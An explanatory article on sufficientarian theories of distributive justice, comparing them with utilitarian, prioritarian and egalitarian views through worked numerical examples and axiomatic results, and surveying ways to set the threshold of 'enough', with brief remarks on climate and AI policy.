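# Sufficientarianism in climate and AI policy: securing a minimum for everyone before reducing inequality

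## What does sufficientarianism say?

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice is chiefly, or first, a matter of everyone having enough. A person has enough when they reach a certain threshold of income, well-being, safety or some other good. Sufficientarians care most about people below that threshold, but they disagree about where it lies and whether justice demands anything more once everyone has reached it.

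Sufficientarianism is a view about distributive justice, the part of political philosophy about how a society's laws and institutions should distribute benefits and burdens. No government can avoid this subject because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* entry points out, leaving present arrangements alone is also a choice about who gets what.

### Currency and pattern

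A theory of distributive justice needs a currency (the thing being distributed) and a pattern (a rule for telling better distributions from worse ones).

Before anyone can apply sufficientarianism, its defenders have to say what people should have enough of. The economist Amartya Sen put a similar question, the currency question, to egalitarians in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?" Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, took Sen to be asking which aspects of a person's condition count in their own right, and not just as a cause of, or a stand-in for, something else. The usual candidates are well-being, resources, and capabilities (roughly, what a person is able to do and be). Cohen considers people who need twice the normal share of resources because half of it goes on something like kidney dialysis. Equal incomes would leave them with much less well-being than their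 neighbours, and a minimum income that ignored the dialysis would leave them below any decent minimum of health.

Sufficientarians hold that people below the threshold have a special claim to benefits, which people above it do not have. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, however it is distributed. Egalitarians hold that it is bad or unjust in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, with no cut-off.

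People often run the egalitarian and prioritarian patterns together, and Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, pulled them apart with an analogy. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe. They would find it just as hard if nobody were standing lower down. In the same way, prioritarians think that a badly off person's claim depends on how badly off she is, and would be as strong if nobody else were doing better. Egalitarians care about the comparison itself. Sufficientarians side with prioritarians on this point, since whether someone has enough is a fact about her own level. (What it takes to have enough may still depend on how others live, if being much poorer than everyone else makes a person unable to take part in ordinary life.)

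In easy cases, all four patterns lead to the same choice. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, imagines a choice between feeding a starving stranger and feeding one who is only slightly hungry. A utilitarian feeds the starving stranger if the food does more good there, a prioritarian because that stranger is worse off, and an egalitarian because it narrows the gap between them. A sufficientarian does so because the starving stranger is further from having enough. We can therefore learn very little about which principle people hold from their support for a policy that helps the destitute.

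### Frankfurt's scarcity case

The modern debate started with "Equality as a Moral Ideal", a 1987 essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt rejected the belief that economic equality matters in itself. He argued that people who say inequality troubles them are usually troubled, in fact, because some people have too little. He proposed instead a "doctrine of sufficiency", which holds that each person should have enough, and that if everyone did, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

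In sufficientarianism, "enough" means more than bare survival. For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than he has. Frankfurt added that "enough" refers to meeting a standard, not reaching a limit, so the doctrine puts no ceiling on wealth.

The essay's best-known argument concerns scarcity. Ten people each need 5 units of a resource, such as food or medicine, to stay alive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets an equal share of 4 units, all ten die. If eight people get 5 units each, they live and the other two die. Frankfurt thought it grotesque to insist on equal shares here. The unequal split can't be justified as helping the worst off either, because the two who die gain nothing from it. This matters for the "difference principle" of the political philosopher John Rawls, which permits economic inequalities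 only when they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If the principle is applied only to the worst-off position, it favours neither outcome, since the worst off die in both. A fuller version that breaks ties by comparing the next worst off, and so on upwards, favours saving eight.

The case shows that equal shares can be the worst possible division when a resource does no good until a person has a certain amount of it. This is a problem for anyone who treats equal shares as an unbending rule, but few egalitarians do. Most of them, as Parfit notes, value well-being as well as equality, so they can save the eight and still regret the inequality. They can also pick the eight by a fair lottery, which gives each person the same 80 per cent chance of living. Utilitarians and prioritarians would save the eight too, so the case does not favour sufficiency over any of these views.

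Frankfurt's example of ten people also relies on a threshold that nobody disputes. Five units matter only because of what they do for a human body. Knight makes the general point in *Enough Is Too Much* with an example about pills. If a person needs 100 pills to be free of severe pain and any further pills are only decorative, the hundredth pill is important on every credible theory, though for different reasons. A distinctively sufficientarian threshold has to matter in itself, not just as a means to utility, equality or priority. Frankfurt's example gives no evidence of such a threshold.

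The case doesn't support any conclusion about surplus either, because the 40 units run out before anyone has more than enough. If there were 60 units, all ten people could have their 5, with 10 left over. Frankfurt's doctrine implies, perhaps rightly, that it wouldn't matter morally if one person took all 10.

Benbaji observes in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* that Frankfurt's aim was mainly critical and that his positive case for sufficiency was incomplete. Frankfurt did not go back and complete it, so other philosophers had to work out what the view was. When the essay reappeared in the 2015 book *On Inequality*, it was only "slightly revised", according to Weithman's review of the same title.

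### The positive, negative and shift theses

Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, separated two claims that Frankfurt had made together. The positive thesis is that bringing people up to the threshold is especially important. The negative thesis is that no distributive principle, such as equality or priority, applies among people who all have enough.

A person can accept the positive thesis and reject the negative one. As Knight remarks, the importance of having enough does not imply that equality is irrelevant; Frankfurt stipulated that separately. According to the summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007), Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement those of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

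Few authors entirely reject the positive thesis, as Casal wrote, so holding it hardly distinguishes sufficientarians from others. The negative thesis is distinctive, but many people find it hard to believe. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) proposes a position between the two. It holds that sufficientarians should claim that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change. The second claim is the shift thesis. The change can be one of weight or of kind, and Shields argues that a view built on this thesis escapes the main objections to Frankfurt's.

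Schooling shows how distributive reasons might change in kind at the threshold. Up to some level, education is good for a child whatever other children have, because reading and arithmetic are useful in themselves. Beyond that level, much of its value may lie in helping the child compete with others for jobs. A sufficientarian could say that what matters is education's direct benefit to the child below the threshold and fair competition above it. Equality would then matter a good deal among the well educated, which the negative thesis rules out. The negative thesis is the extreme case of the shift thesis, in which distributive reasons stop altogether at the threshold.

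Sufficientarianism differs from prioritarianism by giving a particular threshold special importance. Prioritarians also think people's claims weaken as they become better off, but only gradually, with no special level. Casal describes two ways to make a level special. One keeps the prioritarian view but makes the weight of a benefit drop abruptly at the threshold. The other, which Casal prefers, treats sufficiency as a duty to prevent particular harms, such as hunger or lack of shelter. Such a duty is satiable, meaning that it can be met in full. For example, the duty to feed a hungry stranger ends once he has eaten properly. This second account seems to fit safe drinking water better than income, since extra income nearly always does some good.

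### Timmer's three claims

Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, argues that these theses are the wrong place to start, because they hide what sufficientarians share with their rivals. Timmer defines the view by three claims instead:

- The continuum claim: at least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on one scale of the same good. "Not enough money" and "enough money" are both stretches of the scale of money.
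- The priority claim: we have non-instrumental reasons to prioritise benefits in certain ranges over benefits in others.
- The deficiency claim: the lower a range is on the scale, the more priority it has.

Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept the first claim, but they reject the second. They may aim to get people into a certain range, but only because doing so promotes equality or priority. Rawls rejects the first claim but accepts the second. He ranks basic liberties above fair opportunity, and fair opportunity above the distribution of resources, but these are different goods measured on different scales. The third claim rules out giving priority to people above the threshold, a view that nobody holds.

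The definition is broad. The philosopher Larry Temkin, a leading egalitarian, allows that the urgency of great suffering may explain some of the priority we give to people in need, and by Timmer's test that makes him a sufficientarian who gives sufficiency a minor role. Timmer accepts this result. But if both Frankfurt and Temkin are sufficientarians, we learn little about how someone would spend a budget from knowing that they are one. The definition is still useful because it clarifies the dispute, which is then about how much priority the lower range gets and what rule, if any, governs the upper one.

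### Lexical priority

The strongest form of priority is lexical priority, under which any gain in the first aim outweighs every gain in the second. The name comes from dictionaries, which list every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Rawls ranks basic liberties above income in this way, so no increase in income, even for the poorest, can justify sacrificing basic liberties.

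Suppose the threshold is 100 units of well-being. One policy would raise a single person from 99 to 100. Another would raise each of 1,000 people from 110 to 150, a total gain of 40,000 units. Lexical priority favors the first policy, even if the second helped a billion people. Weighted priority instead counts a unit below the threshold as some fixed multiple of a unit above it. If the multiple is 50, the first policy scores 50 and the second scores 40,000, so weighted priority favors the second. It favors the first only if the multiple is greater than 40,000.

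According to Knight, most contemporary sufficientarians accept the lexical version but should replace it with the weighted one. Supporters of the lexical version usually say that providing enough, "or as close to enough as is possible", comes before every other distributive goal. They add the qualification because there may not be enough resources for everyone to reach the threshold. Sufficientarians must then decide whether to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold or to reduce the total shortfall.

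### "Enough first" and "enough and nothing more"

Policy slogans often blur the difference between lexical priority and the negative thesis. "Basic needs first" implies that something else matters once those needs are met, while "What matters is that everyone has enough" suggests that nothing else does.

In the earlier example, ten people share 60 units and each needs 5 to survive. Under the rule "enough first, then equality", everyone gets 5 units and the remaining 10 are split equally, so each person ends up with 6. The rule "enough and nothing more" permits that split, but also permits giving one person 15 units and the other nine 5 each. With only 40 units, both rules forbid an equal split, because 4 units each would kill everyone.

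The difference between "enough first, then equality" and "enough and nothing more" matters even before everybody has enough, because someone has to pay for the minimum. Suppose a government can fund safe water for all through either a tax on the very rich or a flat charge on everyone above the threshold, and neither would push anybody below it. Both plans help people in need equally. "Enough first, then equality" favors the tax on the rich. "Enough and nothing more" gives no distributive reason to choose between them, unless the inequality itself would later push some people below the threshold.

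A sufficientarian can also take no position on inequality above the threshold. *Why not More Equality?*, a discussion of Shields's work, distinguishes this agnosticism from indifference to such inequality and describes Shields as agnostic. A programme that guarantees a minimum and never mentions inequality may be agnostic too, so its silence should not be taken as support for the negative thesis. Shields's later survey article, *Sufficientarianism* (2020), goes further and argues, in explicit contrast to Frankfurt, that sufficientarian accounts are more plausible when they make room for other values such as equality.

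### Why climate and AI policy

Climate policy is a natural test because the rival patterns face problems over long periods. Nobody can work out an equal share for each person without knowing how many people will ever live. If we simply add up benefits, Casal notes, future people may be so numerous that their interests outweigh ours and demand enormous sacrifices. A minimum of clean air or safe water is easier to state for each person, whatever the total number, although the cost of providing it still depends on that number. AI policy tests the principle under possible abundance. If AI makes a few people extremely rich while everyone else stays above a decent minimum, the negative thesis implies that no one has a complaint of distributive justice. Many readers will find the thesis hardest to accept in this case. AI also affects the minimum itself, through the water and electricity that data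 centres use and through automated decisions about who receives public support.

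## How does it rank policies differently from egalitarian and prioritarian views?

A starving stranger comes first on all four patterns. The patterns come apart when the biggest gain would go to one person, another person is worst off, and somebody else is just short of having enough. Three people are enough to show this. Mara's well-being is 4, Tom's is 9 and Ines's is 20, and a person needs 10 to have enough. Their government must choose one of four policies:

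- X raises Mara from 4 to 8.
- Y raises Tom from 9 to 10.
- Z raises Ines from 20 to 30.
- E brings Tom and Ines down to Mara's level, so that everyone has 4.

The figures stand for how well a person's whole life goes, not for what the person earns.

### Five rules and four policies

Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the well-being of each of n people. Each pattern then has a simple formula, and sufficientarianism has two.

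- The utilitarian total is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
- A prioritarian sum is g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a function that always rises but rises less with each further unit (in mathematical terms, it is strictly concave). Two common choices for g are the square root, √w, and the natural logarithm, ln w.
- A simple measure of inequality adds up the gaps between every pair of people: |w₁ − w₂| + |w₁ − w₃| + |w₂ − w₃| when there are three of them. Smaller is better.
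- The headcount rule counts the people for whom w is at least 10.
- The shortfall rule adds up max(0, 10 − w) over everyone, so a person at or above 10 contributes nothing. Smaller is better.

Economists call a formula that scores a whole society in this way a social welfare function, and some computer models of climate policy include one. Here are the scores, with the best policy under each rule in bold.

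| | Levels | Total | Sum of √w | Sum of ln w | Sum of gaps | Number with enough | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 4, 9, 20 | 33 | 9.47 | 6.58 | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| X | 8, 9, 20 | 37 | 10.30 | **7.27** | 24 | 1 | **3** |
| Y | 4, 10, 20 | 34 | 9.63 | 6.68 | 32 | **2** | 6 |
| Z | 4, 9, 30 | **43** | **10.48** | 6.98 | 52 | 1 | 7 |
| E | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6.00 | 4.16 | **0** | 0 | 18 |

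Maximising the total favours Z because Ines's gain is the largest. The headcount rule favours Y, the only policy that raises anyone above the threshold. The shortfall rule favours X, which reduces the shortfall by four units, while Y reduces it by one. Pure equality favours E.

The two prioritarian sums rank X and Z differently. Prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each choice of g, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) stresses. The logarithm measures proportional gains, so doubling Mara's level counts for more than raising Ines's by half. Ines would have to reach 40 for her gain to match Mara's under the logarithm, but only about 28 under the square root. Knowing that officials are prioritarians therefore doesn't tell us whether they will fund X or Z. Those who use the logarithm will choose the same policy as the shortfall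 rule.

That agreement ends if Ines stands to gain enough. Suppose Z would give her 1,000 extra units instead of 10, which takes her to 1,020. The logarithmic score of Z rises to 10.51, above the 7.27 for X, so the logarithmic prioritarian switches to Z. The shortfall rule still favours X, because Mara and Tom together are 7 units short under Z, however much Ines gains, and only 3 short under X.

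Some prioritarian functions are so steep that no gain to Ines, however large, can outweigh Mara's. If g(w) is −1/w, raising Mara from 4 to 8 adds 0.125 to the score, while no gain to Ines could add more than 0.05. But three people at Ines's level, each rising from 20 to anything above 120, would together add more than 0.125. On any prioritarian sum, enough people with a given gain will outweigh one person's need, whereas on the shortfall rule no number of people above the line will.

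### The levelling-down objection

Policy E does nothing for Mara, takes 5 units from Tom and 16 from Ines, and removes every gap. Hardly any egalitarian would choose it, but Parfit's levelling-down objection is that egalitarians must still find something good in it. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is in one way an improvement, even when doing so harms some people and benefits nobody.

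We can model egalitarians who also value total well-being by subtracting some multiple of the gaps from the total. With a multiple of 0.3, X scores 29.8, Z 27.4, Y 24.4 and E 12, so this egalitarian funds X. With a multiple of 1.1, X falls to 10.6 and E ranks first. Parfit distinguished moderate egalitarians, who never rank levelling down as better overall, from strong ones, who sometimes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the levelling-down objection applies to moderates as well, since they too hold that E is better than the starting point in one respect.

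Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, traces the force of the levelling-down objection to a principle he calls the welfarist restriction. Leaving aside what people deserve, and choices that change who will exist, a feature of an outcome can't count in its favour if it harms someone and benefits no one. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replies that we already accept that an outcome can be better in one way without being better for anyone. Most people judge it worse in one way for vicious sinners to fare better than saints, even if the saints would be no better off if everyone got what they deserved. Crisp's restriction sets desert aside, so the example does not refute it directly, but it gives him some reason to explain why he makes an exception for desert and not for comparative fairness.

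Sufficientarians and prioritarians don't face this objection, since E scores badly on all their rules. But the headcount and shortfall rules have a similar, milder problem. If Ines fell from 20 to 10 and nobody gained, neither score would change, so these rules would neither favour the loss nor give a reason to prevent it. They therefore violate the strong Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better whenever someone gains and no one loses.

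Moderate egalitarians and prioritarians may never disagree about which policy to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that for any prioritarian ranking, there is some measure of inequality such that "total well-being minus inequality" gives exactly the same ranking. An egalitarian who uses that measure would fund the same projects as a prioritarian, but for different reasons.

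### Transfers, and the people just below the line

The Pigou-Dalton principle is the standard test of whether a ranking favours the worse off. Under this principle, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the recipient gains as much as the giver loses, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected.

Moving one unit from Tom to Mara under policy Y changes the levels from 4, 10 and 20 to 5, 9 and 20. Both prioritarian sums go up. The total stays at 34, so utilitarians are indifferent, which violates the principle. The headcount rule violates it more seriously. It ranks the transfer to the worst-off person as a change for the worse, because Tom drops below 10 and the number of people with enough falls from two to one.

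The headcount rule also favors some transfers from worse-off to better-off people. If a policy starts from 4, 9 and 20, takes all 4 units from Mara, gives one to Tom and throws the other three away, two people have enough instead of one, so the rule ranks the policy above doing nothing. It ranks X equal to doing nothing, because Mara at 8 is still below the threshold. An agency with a headcount target therefore has an incentive to help people like Tom, who need little to reach the threshold, and to leave people like Mara where they are. This bias did no harm in Frankfurt's scarcity case, because nobody could survive on fewer than 5 units, but it is a serious fault when people benefit from gains that still leave them below the threshold.

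The shortfall rule forbids taking from Mara, because her loss of 4 units outweighs Tom's gain of 1. But it ranks the transfer from Tom to Mara as neither better nor worse, because the total shortfall is 6 units before and after. A unit of shortfall counts the same whether the person is at 9 or at 4.

The usual fix is to apply the prioritarian's function, g, only below the threshold. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each outcome gets two scores. The main score is found by capping everyone's well-being at the threshold, applying g to each person's level and adding up the results. The second score, which breaks ties, is the sum of everyone's well-being, with anyone below the threshold counted as if they were at it. With the square root for g, the main scores are 8.99 for X, 8.32 for Y and 8.16 for Z. The same square root favoured Z when Ines's level counted in full, so the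 cap alone changed the result.

This repaired rule still breaks the Pigou-Dalton principle above the line, because moving 5 units from someone at 30 to someone at 20 leaves both scores unchanged. A sufficientarian who dislikes that can apply a concave function in the second score as well. The rule then becomes "enough first, then priority" and satisfies the principle everywhere.

### Crisp's rich and super-rich

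Crisp thinks that indifference to transfers among the well off is correct and that prioritarians are wrong to care about them. His argument begins with the most extreme kind of priority, which puts the worst-off individual ahead of everyone else. Suppose one person is in serious pain and a thousand others are in pain almost as bad. On this view, we should give the worst-off person a chocolate before relieving the pain of the thousand, which Crisp finds almost as absurd as levelling down.

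Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. In Crisp's illustration, raising someone from level 1 to level 2 is worth 100 points, from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and so on down to one point for the step from 100 to 101. Ten people live at level 1 and 15,000 live at level 98. We can either relieve the pain of the ten, raising each by 50 levels, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, raising each by one level. Pain relief is worth 3,775 points per person, or 37,750 in total. The chocolates are worth only 3 points per person but 45,000 in total, so a prioritarian using these weights would choose the chocolates. It takes 12,584 chocolate eaters to outweigh the ten people in pain, compared with 501 for a utilitarian. Other weights would change the number required, but a large enough group would still outweigh the ten.

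Crisp's "Beverly Hills" case is meant to rule out the reply that the number of beneficiaries counts for less when they are well off. There are 10 Rich people at level 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people at level 90, and a supply of fine wine would raise each member of either group by 2. If numbers count for very little near the top, the wine goes to the Rich, which Crisp calls "somewhat absurd". He also draws a much broader conclusion, that at such levels being worse off than somebody else gives a person no priority at all, even if the two groups are the same size.

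Crisp replaces the priority view with a "compassion principle", based on what an impartial and compassionate spectator would choose. Non-trivial benefits to people below a threshold take lexical priority over benefits to people above it. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger the benefit is. Above the threshold, nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests maximising well-being. He accepts the losses that lexical priority imposes on people above the threshold.

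Prioritarians can reply that ordinary weighted priority agrees with Crisp about who should get the wine. By Crisp's own table of weights, the wine is worth 41 points to each of the 10 Rich people and 21 to each of the 10,000 Super-rich, so serving the Rich scores 410 points and serving the Super-rich scores 210,000. Only the version of prioritarianism that discounts the number of people who benefit favours the Rich. The remaining objection to ordinary prioritarianism is the intuition that equal benefits to equal numbers of Rich and Super-rich people would matter equally.

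Temkin doubts that this intuition is about well-being at all. "Beverly Hills" makes readers picture one film star who earns a million dollars a picture and another who earns twenty million, and those two may well be equally well off. Temkin's own test case is about two sisters, Andrea and Becky, who both flourish by any reasonable standard, though Andrea's life is slightly better in every respect. Andrea always happens to find a $20 bill on her weekly walk, and Becky never does. If Temkin were walking with them and spotted a bill on the path, Temkin would cover it with a foot until Andrea had passed so that Becky could find it. Anyone who would do the same thinks that being worse off can matter even among people who have plenty. Temkin thinks it matters because it is comparatively unfair, and notes that prioritarians still need to explain why Becky's being worse off should matter by itself.

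In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa (2024) tests the intuition against three more specific versions of the case and arrives at a compromise with two thresholds, a fixed one based on Crisp's view and a moving one that reflects relative fairness.

The chocolate case is harder for prioritarians, because their view implies that enough small pleasures outweigh agony. They could rule that trivial benefits never count against severe pain, and Crisp can hardly object, since he already excludes trivial benefits from the compassion principle. His principle also has an aggregation problem. Suppose one person is in a torture chamber at level 1 and several thousand people have migraines at level 20, all of them below the threshold. If we add up weighted benefits, enough migraine sufferers will outweigh the torture victim. Crisp answers that we can give the size of each benefit so much weight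 that this doesn't happen. But a prioritarian could give size the same weight in the chocolate case, without a threshold. Crisp's threshold only stops the claims of people above it from outweighing those of the badly off, not the claims of other people below it.

### What the axioms prove

Examples show that the rules disagree, but not everything a person accepts by adopting one. To find that out, economists state general conditions, called axioms, and prove which rules satisfy all of them.

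The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only prioritarian rankings depend solely on people's well-being, treat everyone alike, and satisfy the strong Pareto principle, the Pigou-Dalton principle, separability and continuity. Separability means that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking, so in choosing between X and Z we can ignore Tom, who has 9 either way. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in well-being never overturn a ranking. Sufficientarians who accept the first three conditions therefore have to reject at least one of the other three. The two-score rule above violates both the Pigou-Dalton principle and continuity.

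Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) did the same for the headcount rule in *Sufficientarianism* (not Shields's survey of the same name). They measure well-being from 0 to 1 and use four axioms, which include separability and the condition that an outcome is no worse if some people gain and nobody loses. Under their threshold axiom, there is some level such that it's better for everyone to be exactly at that level than for one person to be below it and all the others to share any other level, however high.

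The last axiom, absolute individual improvement, is the surprising one. Suppose policy A is better than policy B. If one person is then given the best possible life under A, and that same person's wellbeing under B changes in any way, the axiom implies that B still can't be better than A.

Utilitarians would reject this axiom. Suppose A gives Mara 0.9 and Tom 0.2, while B gives Mara 0.1 and Tom 0.6. A has the higher total, 1.1 against 0.7. If Mara instead gets 1 under A and 0.95 under B, B has the higher total, 1.55 against 1.2. Switching to B then seems sensible, since Mara does very well either way and Tom does much better under B, but the axiom forbids it.

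Alcantud and colleagues prove that a complete and consistent ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is the headcount rule for some threshold. The negative thesis follows, since all outcomes in which everyone has enough are equally good under this rule. They say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable must reject the rule, and they don't present the axioms as ideals. The axiom about Mara's best possible life will give many readers a reason to reject it.

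Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the headcount rule without assuming a threshold or even a scale of well-being. They rank distributions of goods, such as food and clean water. Their central axiom, sufficientarian judgment, says that if everyone starts with the same bundle of goods and a change to Alice's bundle makes society worse off, no change to Bob's bundle can afterwards make society better off. They show that this axiom, together with separability and equal treatment of persons, is equivalent to classifying every bundle as sufficient or insufficient and counting the people who have a sufficient one.

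The core of the proof is that a contradiction arises if there are three grades of bundle: good, middling and bad. Suppose everyone starts with a middling bundle and Alice's becomes bad, which makes society worse. Bob's then becomes good. Separability implies that this second change is an improvement, because it would have been one had Alice kept her middling bundle, but sufficientarian judgment implies that it can't be. There are therefore at most two grades. An axiom that sounds like extreme concern for the person left behind thus leads to a rule that ignores every difference among people below the line. If we also assume that goods can't replace one another, so that extra food never makes up for lost water, the sufficient class usually becomes a list of minimum amounts, one for each good.

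Neither result supports the shortfall rule or Crisp's principle, which both distinguish between being slightly short and being desperate. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, supply axioms for views like these. (The "critical levels" concern the value of adding people to a population.) They assume strict priority below the threshold, the strong Pareto principle, equal treatment and continuity on each side of the threshold separately, and some conditions on population. The resulting rankings first compare the people below the threshold by a concave sum, and compare everyone else only if that produces a tie.

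Bossert and colleagues' class of rankings allows a fixed penalty for each person below the line, added to that person's shortfall. Consider a simplified version without the extra weight for the very badly off, in which lower scores are better. X has two people below the line with a total shortfall of 3 units, and Y has one person with a shortfall of 6. If the penalty is 1 unit, X scores 3 + 2 = 5 and Y scores 6 + 1 = 7, so X ranks higher. If it is 5 units, X scores 13 and Y scores 11, so Y ranks higher. As the penalty grows, the ranking approaches the headcount rule. The two sufficientarian rules are therefore the ends of one range, and how far to go towards the headcount end depends on how much we think crossing the line matters in itself. Bossert and colleagues also show that a principle favouring transfers across the threshold excludes the headcount end.

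Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, separate two questions that the earlier papers answer together. A grading rule classifies each person as having enough or not, while a ranking determines which of two imperfect societies is better. They prove that a grading rule works by thresholds exactly when it meets three modest conditions: having more never changes a person's grade from enough to not enough, one person's grade doesn't depend on what others have, and the same standard applies to everybody. The standard may consist of several alternative minimum packages, any one of which is enough.

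Two governments could agree about who has too little and still disagree about whom to help, because the grades alone don't settle that. Basili and colleagues derive a headcount ranking from the grades, and also two rankings based on how far people are from the threshold. The first of these two adds up the distances. The second compares the largest distance, then the next largest, and so on. Both rank X higher in the example, but they differ over moving a unit from Tom to Mara after policy Y. The first treats the transfer as neutral because the sum of distances stays at 6, while the second ranks it as an improvement because the largest distance falls from 6 to 5.

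### Why strict priority conflicts with continuity

Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, any outcome close enough to the first is also better than the second. The headcount rule fails this test. Suppose 10 is enough. The rule ranks (10, 10, 10) above (10, 0, 0), as it should. But if everyone in the first society drops to 9.999, nobody there has enough, so the rule prefers the second society, where two people have nothing. Cato and Chung (2023), in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, prove that headcount rules violate continuity whatever the currency of justice, even when "enough" combines several goods.

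The shortfall rule has no such jump. Lowering three people from 10 to 9.999 creates a total shortfall of 0.003, which is still far better than a shortfall of 20. But a jump appears if a sufficientarian also values gains above the line once everyone has enough. Nobody is short in either (10, 10, 20) or (10, 10, 1,020), and Ines is vastly better off in the second, so the second is better. If Mara then loses a thousandth of a unit in the second society, she falls below the line, and strict priority for shortfalls makes (10, 10, 20) the better outcome. Any loss to Mara, however small, would reverse the ranking. Any view that gives strict priority to shortfalls and some value to gains above the line will conflict with continuity in this way.

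Sufficientarians can avoid the conflict by giving no value to gains above the line, but then Z is no better than doing nothing, even when it brings Ines 1,000 units. Alternatively, they can give up strict priority. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) describes a "weak sufficientarianism" in which the extra weight for the badly off shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach the threshold. One formula that fits this description scores a person at level w as w − (10 − w)² if w is below 10, and as w otherwise. X then adds 36 points, Y adds 2 and Z adds 10, so X ranks first. If Ines gains 1,000 units, Z ranks first. The ranking is continuous and keeps Crisp's indifference to transfers among the well off, but a large enough gain to Ines can outweigh Mara's need, as it can for a prioritarian.

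Cato and Chung discuss two other sufficientarians, Ben Davies and Lasse Nielsen, who defend the jump. Davies argues that a sufficientarian can break continuity in well-being and still respect it across everything that matters, including people's autonomy. Cato and Chung answer that this is logically impossible, because a ranking that jumps when only well-being changes slightly also jumps in the wider space that includes well-being. Nielsen objects to using numbers because they make it seem that there is always one more unit to add, whereas values such as autonomy or reasonable contentment may have a point at which a person has them in full.

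Nielsen's suggestion works best if such a value is the only one at stake. Ines's extra thousand units would then be worth nothing, so strict priority would not override any gain. If the units do improve her life in some way that matters, the conflict remains.

Another response is to replace the single threshold with a range. *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* (Cato, 2024) considers a case with a threshold of 10 in which one person has 9 and another has 10,000. The headcount rule prefers that both have 11, even though the richer person loses 9,989 units and the poorer person gains only 2. Cato's rule counts one outcome as better only if it has fewer people below each threshold in the range. With a range from 10 to 50, neither outcome is better than the other, but giving both people 51 would still be an improvement. However, the rule often gives no answer. With a range from 8 to 10,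 it can't rank X against Y, because X leaves fewer people below 8 and Y leaves fewer below 10, and the government still has to fund one of them.

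## How can the level of "enough" be set?

The choice between helping Mara and helping Tom assumed that 10 units of well-being are enough. If 9 were enough, Tom would need no help, and if the threshold were 25, Ines would fall short as well. Sufficientarians therefore have to say where the threshold lies and why. Some base it on how people feel about their own lives, and others on what any human life requires.

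### Five accounts of "enough"

Frankfurt's test is reasonable contentment. Someone with enough money may still be unhappy, he writes, but cannot reasonably suppose that more money would make him "significantly less unhappy" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'On Inequality' argues that instead of the same, we should all have enough*). The New Rambler's *Why Equality Matters* points out that extra money could still make such a person somewhat happier. The test gives a sensible answer for a wealthy widower whose grief no pay rise would relieve, but it works less well for a man on a comfortable income who is miserable because he can't afford a yacht. Frankfurt can reply that this man ought to be content, but then we need another standard for what a person ought to be content with.

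Crisp sets the threshold at the point where his impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion, and tentatively suggests that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. The spectator pities a hungry child but not a film star who wants better wine, as Crisp intended. Yet a millionaire whose marriage has collapsed can also arouse a good deal of compassion, although he is far better off than most people. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, notes that Crisp later described the relevant feeling as a "modified form of compassion that tracks just claims". If so, we must know which claims are just before we can use compassion to find the threshold.

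A third group of philosophers appeals to basic needs, the things that people require whatever else they want. Food, water and shelter are on every list, and some lists add a chance to take part in social life. This account explains why it matters more for a family to be able to cook than to run a luxury car. It works less well for someone who is fed and housed but isolated and illiterate. Davies (2023) argues in *What Do 'Humans' Need?* that if bare subsistence is the threshold, everything else this person lacks counts as a luxury.

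The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a more demanding standard. She argues that governments should secure for every citizen a threshold level of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play. Because capabilities are opportunities, her account can distinguish a person who is fasting from one who is starving, even if both eat equally little. It is harder to apply to people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from ever forming long-term plans, however much help they receive. They can never reach the threshold for practical reason, yet many of those who care for them report that they live happily and in loving relationships.

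If some people can never reach the threshold, one response is to bring them as close to it as possible. Davies finds this hard to justify. Philosophers chose autonomy as a threshold because a small gain that takes someone past it can transform her life. That reason doesn't apply to someone who will never reach it, and more autonomy may not improve her life at all.

In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) say that people have enough when they are free from "significant pressure against succeeding in central aspects of human life". These include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. Only opportunities count, so someone who has a good chance of success but declines to use it is not under duress.

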